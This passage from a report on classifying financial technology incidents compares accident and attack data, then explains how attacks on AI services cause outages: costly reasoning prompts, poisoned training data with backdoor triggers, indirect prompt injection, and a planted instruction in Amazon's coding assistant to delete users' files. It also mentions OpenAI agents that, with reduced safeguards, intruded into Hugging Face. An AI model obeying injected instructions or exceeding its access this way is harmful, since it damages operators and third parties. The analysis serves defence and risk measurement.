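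The operator's intent is easier to investigate, because companies have staff, emails and test plans, and it also matters to police and courts. But if it is the only thing on record, the Hugging Face intrusion becomes an accident, in the same group as a routing error. Carelessness would also be easy to overlook. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into anything, but it gave them reduced safeguards, left its monitoring off and failed to act on a warning from May. FIRE can accommodate carelessness better than a simple choice between malicious and accidental, since an operator could report management failure, which includes failing to correct known problems.

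A third option is to record conduct and leave out intent. Security analysts already do something similar with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by immediate aim, such as stealing credentials or moving across a network. An analyst could describe much of the Hugging Face intrusion in these terms without knowing who was behind it.

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that frameworks such as ATT&CK do not yet fully cover what AI agents do on their own. ATT&CK has entries for individual techniques but not for an agent that chooses its own targets or runs an entire attack. The paper relies on a study by Anthropic of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, so the gap concerns how much of an attack the AI carries out and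 would remain even if a human criminal were behind every attack. The paper also finds that financial authorities are mostly strengthening their existing rules on cyber risk and resilience instead of creating separate ones for AI, so any new category may well have to fit into forms like FIRE.

The best solution is probably to record separately whether the intruder adapted to defences and whether any person wanted the harm. Neither is true of a routing error, and both are true when a criminal hacks a bank. OpenAI's agents adapted to defences, but no person wanted the harm. The response team needs to know about adaptation on the day of the incident and can often find out from its own logs. Police and lawyers need to know about intent, which may take months to establish. This approach would preserve the strongest argument for separate categories but base it on adaptation instead of malice.

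Human intent, once known, would still affect the response. OpenAI could stop its agents and share its records with Hugging Face, which a criminal gang would not do. OpenAI also had no reason to demand a ransom or sell the data.

Protecting the service whatever the cause avoids most of these difficulties but gives little weight to events like these two, neither of which is known to have stopped an important service for long. A bank that judged incidents only by its impact tolerances might record almost nothing, even though an intruder had been inside its systems.

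### Testing whether people agree

Existing records can't show how often investigators face this problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Its entries have optional fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure, but Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that contributors fill them in inconsistently. Most entries contain only basic facts such as the date, the system involved and who was harmed.

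A trial could provide better evidence. Researchers would give the same incident reports to several coders from security, operations and supervision, who would classify them independently under each framework. The researchers would then measure how far the coders agreed beyond what chance would produce. A common measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

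Suppose two coders sort 100 reports into malicious and non-malicious, and each puts 50 in each group. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If they agree on 60, kappa is 0.2, and the category would be a poor basis for statistics or rules.

The coders should classify each incident from reports made at more than one stage. For the Hugging Face incident, one group could work from the victim's announcement of 16 July and another from OpenAI's account of 26 August. If coders agreed little on early reports but closely on final ones, firms could use the categories for statistics but should not wait to classify an incident before responding. If coders agreed on everything except autonomous agents, an extra field might be enough. If they often wanted to mark the same incident as both a dependency failure and an attack, the case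 for treating the two as a single risk would be stronger.

Coders can all apply a poor definition in the same way, so their agreement would not be enough to show that a category is useful. Researchers would also need to check whether incidents in different categories called for different responses. They could, for example, compare how long firms took to contain the incidents and which measures worked. The Financial Stability Board plans a workshop in 2027 on firms' and authorities' experience with FIRE. If firms and authorities have used FIRE for enough real incidents by then, they could supply the reports for such a trial.

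## How much disruption happens without an attacker

Even if everyone classified incidents the same way, a bank would need to know how many accidents and attacks to expect before dividing its budget between them. Accidents far outnumber attacks in the records of European financial firms and telecoms operators. The evidence is much weaker for AI services, and for the total harm that each kind of incident causes.

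### Accidents at banks

The Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026) covers only non-malicious technology incidents at banks, and a companion report from December 2018 covered malicious ones. Authorities from 16 jurisdictions took part in the 2026 report's survey, and the incident findings cover 12 of those jurisdictions from 2022 to 2024.

The Committee asked the authorities which of FIRE's root-cause categories they saw most often. Eight jurisdictions named gaps in change control, and seven named gaps in design, development and testing. Six named problems with capacity and performance, and six named operational failures at outside suppliers.

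These figures count jurisdictions, not incidents, so a country where bad changes caused 500 incidents adds the same to the total as one where they caused five. The figures therefore don't show that problems with change control cause most incidents, or that they do more harm than a shortage of capacity. First and third place are also only two jurisdictions apart. Because the Committee left out attacks, its survey cannot show what share of all incidents are accidents. Adding the 2018 report would not help, since it covers how banks manage cyber threats and the two reports are more than seven years apart.

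The survey shows that accidents can be severe. In one jurisdiction, a failed system migration disrupted services for about 10% of the population. In another, a similar failure made critical banking operations unavailable for several days. In a third case, data centre operators modified the cooling system without following the proper procedure. The building overheated, and several major banks lost their systems in the emergency shutdown.

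Banks also make so many changes that even a very low failure rate causes regular incidents. One bank told the Committee that it made more than 5 million changes in 2025 while greatly reducing its failure rate. If only one change in 100,000 failed, that bank would have had more than 50 failures that year.

### Attacks and accidents in the same records

DORA gives a better comparison because it requires EU financial firms to report major technology incidents of every kind. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), published by the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs), counts 3,383 of them. Firms classified 51% as system failures, 27% as external events, 18% as payment-related and 10% as cybersecurity incidents. The shares add up to more than 100% because firms can choose several types for one incident. About a third of the cybersecurity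 incidents involved floods of traffic, and nearly a third involved stolen or manipulated data.

Most of the incidents did little harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions. But the ESAs do not break down clients, downtime or costs by cause, so their figures can be used to compare how often attacks and accidents happen, but not how much harm each does. The ESAs suggest the low number of cybersecurity incidents may mean firms' defences work. If so, the 10% reflects only the attacks that got past those defences, and it would be a poor reason to spend less on them.

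Telecoms records also include user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the incident. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analysed 188 significant incidents for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost | User hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 4.8 million |
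| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 12.3 million |

Malicious incidents were rare, but the average one led to more than twice as many lost user hours as the average system failure. Arson and cut or stolen cables accounted for practically all the user hours lost to malicious actions, and hacking for few. Faulty software changes and updates caused the loss of more than 500 million user hours, nearly three times as many as all malicious incidents combined.

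ENISA also publishes figures for a wider group of sectors, including energy, health, transport, banking and public administration, but the comparison is much less stable in those figures.

| Year | Malicious incidents | User hours lost to them | System failures | User hours lost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 134 | 89 million | 238 | 785 million |
| 2021 | 164 | 3,103 million | 281 | 904 million |
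| 2022 | 256 | 12,966 million | 645 | 11,419 million |
| 2023 | 457 | 3,397 million | 625 | 3,492 million |
| 2024 | 466 | 805 million | 753 | 619 million |
| 2025 | 941 | 22 million | 447 | 187 million |

From 2020 to 2024, system failures outnumbered malicious incidents every year, but malicious incidents caused more lost user hours in three of the five years. In 2025, there were twice as many malicious incidents as system failures, but they caused about a ninth as many lost user hours. The average malicious incident that year affected about 9,500 users and lasted nine hours, compared with 56,000 users and 48 hours for the average system failure. A few very long entries may explain much of the difference in duration, since 80% of the hours for system failures fall in a single quarter.

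The data has other problems. The 106 system failures of 2019 are recorded as lasting 12 million hours in total, or almost 13 years each, which must be an error. New EU reporting rules took effect in October 2024, so the figures for 2025 may not be comparable with earlier ones. An incident with two causes is also counted in full under both. The exact totals are therefore unreliable, but the table is still a good reason not to infer harm from frequency. A firm that looked only at incident counts would have ranked the two causes the wrong way round in four of the six years.

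### Outages at AI providers

None of these records separates out incidents that involve AI. The main evidence on those incidents comes from AI providers' own status pages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) examined failures and recoveries at eight language-model services from three providers, and noted how few such studies existed.

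Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, has since built a much larger registry covering 17 model developers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu combined status pages with post-mortems, archived web pages, and news and forum reports, then merged duplicates. Merging matters because companies record outages differently. On 10 July 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage.

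After merging, Wu had 3,085 incidents. Of these, 709 disrupted services that software developers use and lasted between one hour and 24 hours.

| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| Nine Chinese developers | 96 | 286 | 3.0 hours |
| Six other developers | 135 | 575 | 4.3 hours |
| All 17 | 709 | 2,587 | 3.6 hours |

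Anthropic had more disruptions than OpenAI, but they were shorter. Each company's disruptions add up to roughly 5% of the hours in the period. A typical customer would have lost less than that, because many disruptions affect only some models or functions. The averages also leave out disruptions shorter than an hour, so most recoveries were probably faster than the table's averages. At least one of the 17 developers was having a disruption of this kind in about one hour out of seven.

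Where companies stated a cause, 27% of the disruptions came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new release or a changed setting, 19% from overload, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. These resemble the causes that bank supervisors named in the Basel survey. But vendors left the root cause out of 95% of their status reports. If the same is true of the 709 disruptions, the percentages are based on about 35 of them.

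Engineers inside a company know more about its incidents than outsiders do. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents in large-scale language-model services into infrastructure failures, model configuration failures, failures of the software that runs the model, and operational failures. The people who sorted them agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, which suggests the categories are reliable. But none of the four categories is for attacks, so the result does not show that engineers could tell an attack from a fault.

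User complaints offer a check on what providers disclose. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of 3.7 million problems that Americans reported to the website Downdetector. The analysis counts the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Four major AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may come from user growth, because a service with more users gets more complaints when it fails.

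The harm from an outage depends on where the customer uses AI. Wu tested this with automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain, where releases of new trading programs and trades by existing ones are both public. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new programs fell by about a third, with a plausible range from 8% to 51%. Existing programs traded as usual. The traders seem to have relied on AI to write their software but not to run it, whereas an outage would hold up payments at a bank that needs a model's answer to process them.

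### Degraded answers at Anthropic

Status pages and complaint counts work best when a service stops. Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025 are the best-documented case of a service giving worse answers while it kept running. Anthropic's post-mortem explains why such problems are hard to measure.

The first bug misdirected relatively few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made it much worse. The second began on 25 August and made the model occasionally choose very unlikely words, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third appeared when engineers, trying to fix an older problem, removed a workaround from December 2024 that they thought they no longer needed. This exposed a deeper fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips.

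The bugs overlapped, and each had different symptoms on different platforms. With the third bug, the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic says its own checks failed because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores didn't drop, and because privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The company has since promised to test quality continuously on the systems that customers use.

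In the worst hour, 16% of requests were misdirected, but about 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

If the first bug's starting rate of 0.8% held for the 24 days until 29 August, and every affected answer was useless, the loss equalled a complete outage of about 4.6 hours. That is longer than Anthropic's average disruption in Wu's registry, and the estimate leaves out the worst days. The true loss may have been smaller because many of the affected answers were probably still usable, but bad answers are also harder to notice than an outage.

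Little of this would appear in outage statistics. *Model output quality* (2025), the status-page record of the incident, shows Anthropic still monitoring its fixes on 12 September and closing the incident on 17 September. Wu's 709 disruptions include none longer than 24 hours, so an incident that stays open for days is excluded.

Even requests that fail completely can look successful. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host freely downloadable models, found that some return a success code with an error message, or send an empty reply, when a request fails. A bank's monitoring software could record those requests as normal unless it also checked the content of the replies.

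### Why the counts may mislead

Providers choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), a notice from 8 July, reports an investigation and then a full recovery, but gives no cause. OpenAI's availability figures also combine all models, customer tiers and types of error, so a bank that uses one model cannot work out its own downtime from them. A company that suffered an attack might have good reasons to publish just as little.

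Some attacks may therefore be recorded as faults. A deliberate flood of requests and a sudden rush of customers both exhaust a provider's capacity. According to the technology blog tianpan.co (2026), providers need months to add specialised chips and tend to run short when a new product becomes popular. An engineer who sees an overloaded service may therefore attribute it to customer demand and look no further. ENISA's figures for 2025 include 473 incidents with an unknown cause, about half the number of malicious incidents.

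The ESAs left out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025, because they had not received final reports on them by 5 February 2026. A firm files its final report only after it has analysed the root cause. If attacks take longer to investigate than faults, the published figures understate the share of incidents caused by attacks.

DORA's counting rules may also inflate the count of accidents. Every firm that suffers a major incident reports it, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, while an attack on a single bank produces one. An attack on a shared supplier could also produce dozens, but the known examples from 2025 are accidents. In February of that year, a storage component failed in the system that settles large payments in euros. The system was down for about ten hours, some people received their salaries and pensions late, and the number of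 incident reports jumped.

Telecoms regulators concentrate on outages, so they undercount harm that doesn't interrupt service. An intruder who copies a million customer records while the service keeps running causes no lost user hours. Collections of AI incidents probably undercount service disruptions instead. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined three of the main collections and obtained 9,705 articles, all from the news media. Journalists are more likely to write about a break-in or a scandal than about a model that was slow for two hours.

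The hardest problem is that a few very large events can dominate the total. Suppose a bank has 20 ordinary outages a year, costing £50,000 each, and a 1% annual chance of an attack costing £300 million.

| | Expected loss a year | Most likely record after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outages | £1 million | 200 outages, £10 million |
| Large attack | £3 million | No attacks, no loss |

The attack accounts for three quarters of the expected loss, but there is a 90% chance that it will not appear in ten years of records. A bank that based its budget on those records would spend all of it on outages.

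Accidents can also be extreme, although this example is fair evidence for a separate framework for attacks. In 2023, faulty software changes and updates caused 70% of the user hours that European telecoms customers lost. In 2021, according to ENISA, human error caused 90%. The type of storage fault that stopped euro payments had never been seen before in similar systems anywhere in the world. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in many countries at once. A bank that expected large disruptions only from rare attacks, and treated accidents as frequent but small, would be unprepared for the worst accidents.

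For ordinary outages, the evidence favours protecting the service whatever the cause, because a bank that prepared only for attacks would be unready for most of the interruptions it is likely to face. The evidence does not show that accidents do more total harm than attacks.

### Data that would settle the question

The quickest improvement would be for the EU authorities to publish more of the data they already collect. Firms' reports under DORA contain the cause of each incident, the clients and transactions affected, the downtime and the cost. The ESAs could group reports of the same event, then publish the harm from malicious and non-malicious causes side by side. The cost figures need work first, because firms put the cost at zero in almost 40% of reports, although they are supposed to include the staff time they spend on an incident. They left the field blank in another 15%. The ESAs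 introduced a new reporting tool with automated checks in 2026, and they plan to link incidents to firms' registers of technology contracts. Adding a field for whether an AI model failed, was attacked or helped the attacker would make the data useful for assessing AI risks.

For AI providers, the main gap in the evidence is that some disruptions are unexplained. Independent investigators could examine the companies' internal logs for a random sample of these disruptions. The sample would not need to be large. If they examined 100 and found no attacks, they could be about 95% confident that attacks caused fewer than 3% of all unexplained disruptions, provided that the logs were good enough to reveal an attack.

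Measuring degraded answers requires a different method, because nobody can count incidents that go unnoticed. An outside body could send each major model the same set of questions every hour and publish the error rate. It would have to keep the questions secret and change them regularly, so that providers could not tune their models to the test. The results would show when quality fell, but investigators would still have to look for the cause.

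Large attacks are rare, so banks need to pool their records to estimate how often they happen. A bank with a 1% chance of a large attack each year would see one every 100 years on average, but 1,000 such banks would see about ten a year between them. Pooling would not help much with attacks on a provider that all 1,000 banks share, because each attack would be a single event however many banks reported it.

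## How attacks on AI systems become service failures

An attack on an AI system can reach its users as an outage, a slow service or a run of bad answers, and ordinary faults produce all of these too. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants:

- **Availability breakdown:** other users can no longer get timely and reliable access to the system.
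- **Integrity violation:** the system works against its purpose and gives the output the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise:** the system leaks its training data, its design or information it can look up.
- **Misuse enablement:** someone gets round the owner's restrictions on a generative model, for example to obtain dangerous instructions.

Availability breakdown is the closest to an outage, though Vassilev and colleagues also include attacks that block one of a model's functions or leave it running but unable to give helpful answers. Some of these attacks require only the ability to send the model requests, while others require control over its training data, its internal parameters or the documents it reads.

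An integrity violation can also cause an outage, because a bank that finds its screening model poisoned will probably switch it off while working out which payments to recheck.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that accompanies ATT&CK, lists techniques attackers use to do their final damage. It labels each one by how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

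| Technique | Effect on the service | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of AI Service | Overload makes it slow or unavailable | Demonstrated |
| Cost Harvesting | The bill rises, and requests may queue or fail | Feasible |
| Spamming with Chaff Data | False detections use up reviewers' time | Feasible |
| Erode Dataset Integrity | Staff spend time correcting bad data | Demonstrated |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | Staff repair the model and do its work by hand | Realized |

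Chaff data could stop a bank's payments without slowing its model. If the model correctly referred a flood of near-matches to analysts, the analysts' backlog would hold up everyone else's payments.

### Requests that are costly to process

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *ThinkTrap* (2025) explains that each token takes a full pass through the model, so the computation needed for an answer grows roughly in proportion to its length. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, and the question largely determines how much they write. An attacker can therefore look for short questions that lead to very long working. Limits on the number or size of requests may not stop this, because each request looks normal when it arrives.

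In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such questions in natural language and tested the questions on ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The outputs averaged 18,759 tokens, and the questions drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones. In a test on one open model, detectors that checked both the question and the start of the output caught only 1.6% of the hostile questions.

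Liu and colleagues then simulated a server that handled one request at a time, in order of arrival. The normal traffic was 100 simple factual questions, and they replaced up to a tenth of these with hostile ones. They repeated the test with different limits on response length.

| Longest response allowed (tokens) | Honest requests a minute, no attack | Honest requests a minute, 10% hostile | Loss | Attackers' share of computing time |
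|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

About ten percentage points of each loss come from replacing a tenth of the legitimate questions, and would have occurred even if the replacements had needed little computing time. The rest of each loss is still large. With the longest limit, hostile questions took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up only 1% of requests.

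Most commercial services, however, handle many requests at once. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested a modern server of this kind, which admits a new request as soon as another finishes. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, honest users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for an answer to begin, and each token then took about 7% longer to appear. The long requests held their slots, but honest requests could use the remaining slots.

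This protection failed once hostile requests filled the memory that all users share. New requests had to queue, and the server wasted time interrupting and restarting work. In the worst case Wang and colleagues report, honest users waited 742 times as long as normal for an answer to begin.

### When extra work becomes an outage

The two experiments are compatible, because long requests do much more harm once a service has no spare capacity. Suppose a provider's service has 250 slots, so it can process 250 requests at once. It receives 100 requests a second, and each takes 2 seconds. The average number of busy slots is the arrival rate multiplied by the time per request:

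100 × 2 = 200 slots, or 80% of capacity

Now suppose that 2% of the requests take 40 seconds instead:

mean time = (0.98 × 2) + (0.02 × 40) = 2.76 seconds

slots needed = 100 × 2.76 = 276, or 110% of capacity

The service can finish only about 90.6 requests a second (250 / 2.76) while 100 arrive, so the queue grows by about 9.4 requests every second. After ten minutes, about 5,650 requests are waiting and a new one waits more than a minute for a slot. After an hour, the wait exceeds six minutes. The delays could be worse in practice, because customers' software often resends a request when the answer is late.

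A 38% rise in honest traffic does the same damage:

| Situation | Requests a second | Mean time | Slots needed | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 2 seconds | 200 | 80% |
| 2% of requests take 40 seconds | 100 | 2.76 seconds | 276 | 110% |
| 38% more honest requests | 138 | 2 seconds | 276 | 110% |
| Service stops every request at 10 seconds | 100 | 2.16 seconds | 216 | 86% |

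A monitor that shows only how many slots are busy reads 100% in both overloads. If the provider also records the number of requests and how long each one takes, it can tell whether slower requests or extra requests caused the overload. It still cannot tell whether anyone meant harm, because honest customers might send long, difficult documents at the end of a quarter, and an attacker might send more requests.

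The provider can limit long requests or add capacity without settling that question. Extra capacity will usually end a surge, but an attacker who sees the service recover can send more requests that take a lot of computing power.

Spare capacity also determines how many slow requests an attacker has to send. In this example, 40-second requests fill all the slots once they make up about 1.3% of traffic. If legitimate traffic had used only half the slots, the same 2% would have raised usage to 69% and nobody would have had to queue.

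Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, look at the same problem from the side of a single request. If one step normally takes a share *f* of the total time, and an attack makes that step *A* times slower, the whole request takes longer by a factor of:

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

An attack that slows one step of an AI system can slow the whole system by a smaller factor, because the other steps are less affected. In one experiment from a survey, an attack on a self-driving car's vision system slowed the object-tracking step by a factor of about 454, but the whole system by a factor of only 28.

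A bank that tested one slow payment at a time would miss the harm from an attack that slows its model, because that harm falls on the requests waiting behind. Suppose the bank takes 10 seconds to check a payment, including 2 seconds for the model, and has promised a result within 60 seconds. An attack that makes the model 20 times slower raises the total to 48 seconds, which is still in time. The model would have to become more than 26 times slower before that payment was late. But the provider was overwhelmed by requests that took 40 seconds, which were also only 20 times slower than normal.

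In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, an attack raised demand on a shared cloud service by a factor of only 2.16, but the service was near capacity. The time within which 99% of legitimate requests finished rose by 2.3 to 12.8 times, depending on how unevenly requests arrived.

### Poisoned training or retrieval data

Data poisoning can also make ordinary requests use more computing capacity. If tampered training data teaches a model to keep writing when it should stop, normal use by legitimate users can overload the service. Poisoning can also ruin a model's answers without changing its speed.

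Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents. The documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

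A service built on such a model would fail only on requests containing the phrase. Affected customers would see what looked like an intermittent outage, and the provider's routine tests would probably miss the fault. The researchers used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they chose gibberish as the output partly because it is easy to measure. An attacker who wanted payments released would prefer a wrong answer that looked normal, a malicious form of silent degradation.

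Tuning a model on a bank's own data may not remove hidden triggers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such triggers survived both later tuning and safety training.

Many services also let a model search a collection of documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add to the collection can attack the service without changing the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single crafted document could make a model's answers serve several different malicious purposes. Deleting a bad document is much quicker than retraining a model, but the operator has to find it first. MITRE lists a technique in which the attacker hides a false entry inside a genuine-looking one, so that monitoring tools miss it and nobody can delete it directly.

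Repairs can take longer than the attack. If the bank in the example found false entries in its file of past decisions, it would have to check the file, then retune and test the model. Until it finished, its investigators would have to handle the alerts that the model normally clears. An attack on the model's accuracy would therefore leave the bank short of staff, and customers would face delays.

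### Hidden instructions in what a model reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can follow text in an email or web page as if it were an instruction from the operator. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to a decades-old flaw in which databases run commands typed into a form. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document without ever using the service, and the victim is often the person who asked the model to read it.

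Researchers have shown several ways to disrupt a service like this. Hidden text can instruct a model to carry out a long task before it answers, or forbid it to use one of its tools, such as a search engine. It can also make the model alter its output so that the next program in the chain cannot read it. Each part of the service would then seem to be working, even though the task would not get done.

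Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) measured a related attack in *OverThink*. They put demanding but irrelevant puzzles into web text that reasoning models consulted to answer a question. The models worked through the puzzles, then generally answered the question correctly. On one set of questions, the attack made them up to 46 times slower. The user gets a good answer late, and an accuracy check doesn't detect the delay. In payments and other services with deadlines, a late answer may be as bad as no answer.

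In the capacity example, the 2% of requests that take 40 seconds could come from legitimate customers. An attacker can cause this by altering a web page that the system reads to answer many customers' requests. The provider would find no hostile account to block, so it would have to work out what the slow requests had in common.

AI agents give attackers more ways to cause harm because they can call other software and set themselves further tasks. In March 2026, MITRE added a technique in which injected text pushes an agent into needless searches, repeated tool calls or endless loops, using up its owner's budget. MITRE labels the technique "Feasible". An agent with authority over payments or equipment could also do harm directly, as in the CSIRO researchers' electricity-grid scenario.

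### A shared component or provider

Firms that build AI services rely on other people's models, data, plug-ins and software libraries. An attacker who compromises one of these can reach every firm that uses it, just as a provider's outage can stop many services at once.

In July 2025 someone added a hidden instruction to the public source code of Amazon's AI coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon included the change in an official release of an extension with nearly a million installations, and later withdrew the release. The incident combined a supply-chain compromise with a malicious instruction to an AI system. According to Amazon's security notice, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so the attacker's mistake, rather than a defence, prevented disruption. No service is known to have stopped.

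MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes an earlier, more damaging case called ShadowRay, a series of attacks on companies that used Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many computers. One of Ray's interfaces did not check whether a user had permission to run jobs. Security scans did not cover the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. For seven months, attackers ran their own jobs on victims' machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. MITRE gives an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time, but that figure is hard to check.

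Mining leaves fewer slots for paying customers. In the capacity example, if intruders occupied 60 of the 250 slots, only 190 would remain to meet the ordinary demand for 200. The operator's traffic figures would look normal, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that the company had bought too little hardware.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows that companies that distribute models are also exposed. The known harm was again to confidentiality. But any firm that automatically downloads models or datasets from a compromised supplier has to decide whether to keep using them, and stopping to check them is itself a disruption.

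### What has happened outside laboratories

Supply-chain compromise has the best evidence from real systems, since the Amazon, Ray and Hugging Face cases all involved software in daily use. Prompt injection has the next best evidence. MITRE labels it "Realized" when the attacker types the instruction directly, but only "Demonstrated" when the instruction is hidden in content the model reads. It also labels the poisoning of retrieval data "Demonstrated". The evidence for resource-intensive requests and for poisoned training data that stops a service comes mainly from experiments.

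None of these real cases shows an attack on an AI model stopping an important service for its customers. Such attacks may be rare because attackers find it more profitable to steal data or computing time. Some may also have been recorded as ordinary overloads.

Collections of incidents do not settle the question. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 entries from the AI Incident Database into nine groups. Misuse accounts for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain attacks for 7. The other six groups, which include poisoning and denial of service, account for the remaining nine. Misuse includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection, so the number of prompt injections is unknown. The paper also gives two sample periods, 2019 to 2025 in one place and May to November 2025 in another.

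Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI systems, of which 53.6% exploited the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% how the system was deployed. These categories don't show whether a service failed. Detailed accounts are much scarcer. When the security company Trend Micro contributed a case on a supply-chain attack that could poison a model's development, it reported that ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020.

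A bank therefore has little basis for estimating how often these attacks will interrupt its services. It can better estimate the damage, which depends on things it can measure, such as its spare capacity, its deadlines and how long it can work without the model. Relying more on the model increases the damage from all four routes, which supports a joint estimate for these attacks.

### What defences have achieved

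Limits on how much work each request can cause have the clearest results. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, cutting the maximum response length from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced honest users' loss of throughput from 49.8% to 28.5%. In the capacity example, stopping every request at 10 seconds lowers usage from 110% to 86%. The limits work equally well against a software bug or an unusually hard batch of documents. But they also cut off honest users who need long answers, and in the simulation honest users still lost more than a quarter of their throughput.

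Gu and colleagues distinguish between limiting the work that enters a computationally intensive step and limiting the results that leave it. A limit on results protects only the later steps, because the system has already done all the work. One defence limited the work entering a vision system's tracking step and removed objects that were probably false. It cut missed deadlines under attack from 100% to 0.7%, but it did not restore tracking accuracy, and its designers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

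That gap is common, and it is the strongest reason to keep security testing separate from ordinary load testing. When researchers let an attacker adapt to twelve simple input-cleaning methods, the attacker defeated all twelve. Gu and colleagues also found no defence shown to work across a whole system, from the hostile input to the final result. In one test of a chain of models, the usual protections left the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

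Defences against poisoning and injection are less complete. Firms can check that a dataset has not changed since its publisher released it, but finding a few bad documents in a huge collection may be very difficult. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no current measure fully protects against prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume it will sometimes succeed and limit what a model can do after it reads text from outside. For example, a bank could let one model read a customer's documents and allow only a separate model, which never sees them, to release payments.

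A service under attack may have to restrict honest users whom it cannot tell apart from attackers. Detecting the attack first would spare them, but Vassilev and colleagues point to a proof that detecting deceptive inputs is, in general, as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly. One defence in Gu and colleagues' survey capped the total work a shared service would accept from unidentified users. During an attack, the time within which 99% of honest requests finished fell from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds. However, the service turned away 52.1% of honest but unidentified requests, up from 2.8%. Those requests went to a smaller model instead, and overall accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

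## How the threat of AI-enabled attacks causes outages without an attack

The threat of AI-enabled attacks can take a service down even if no attack reaches it. Operators may break something while rushing to install a security fix, or switch off a system they no longer trust. A government may also block access to an AI model because criminals could misuse it.

These outages happen because defenders believe they have very little time to test patches, the updates that remove vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) from software. In the past, a firm could usually test a patch before installing it because attackers needed time to write an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to attack, but AI has shortened that time.

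### How fast a flaw becomes an attack

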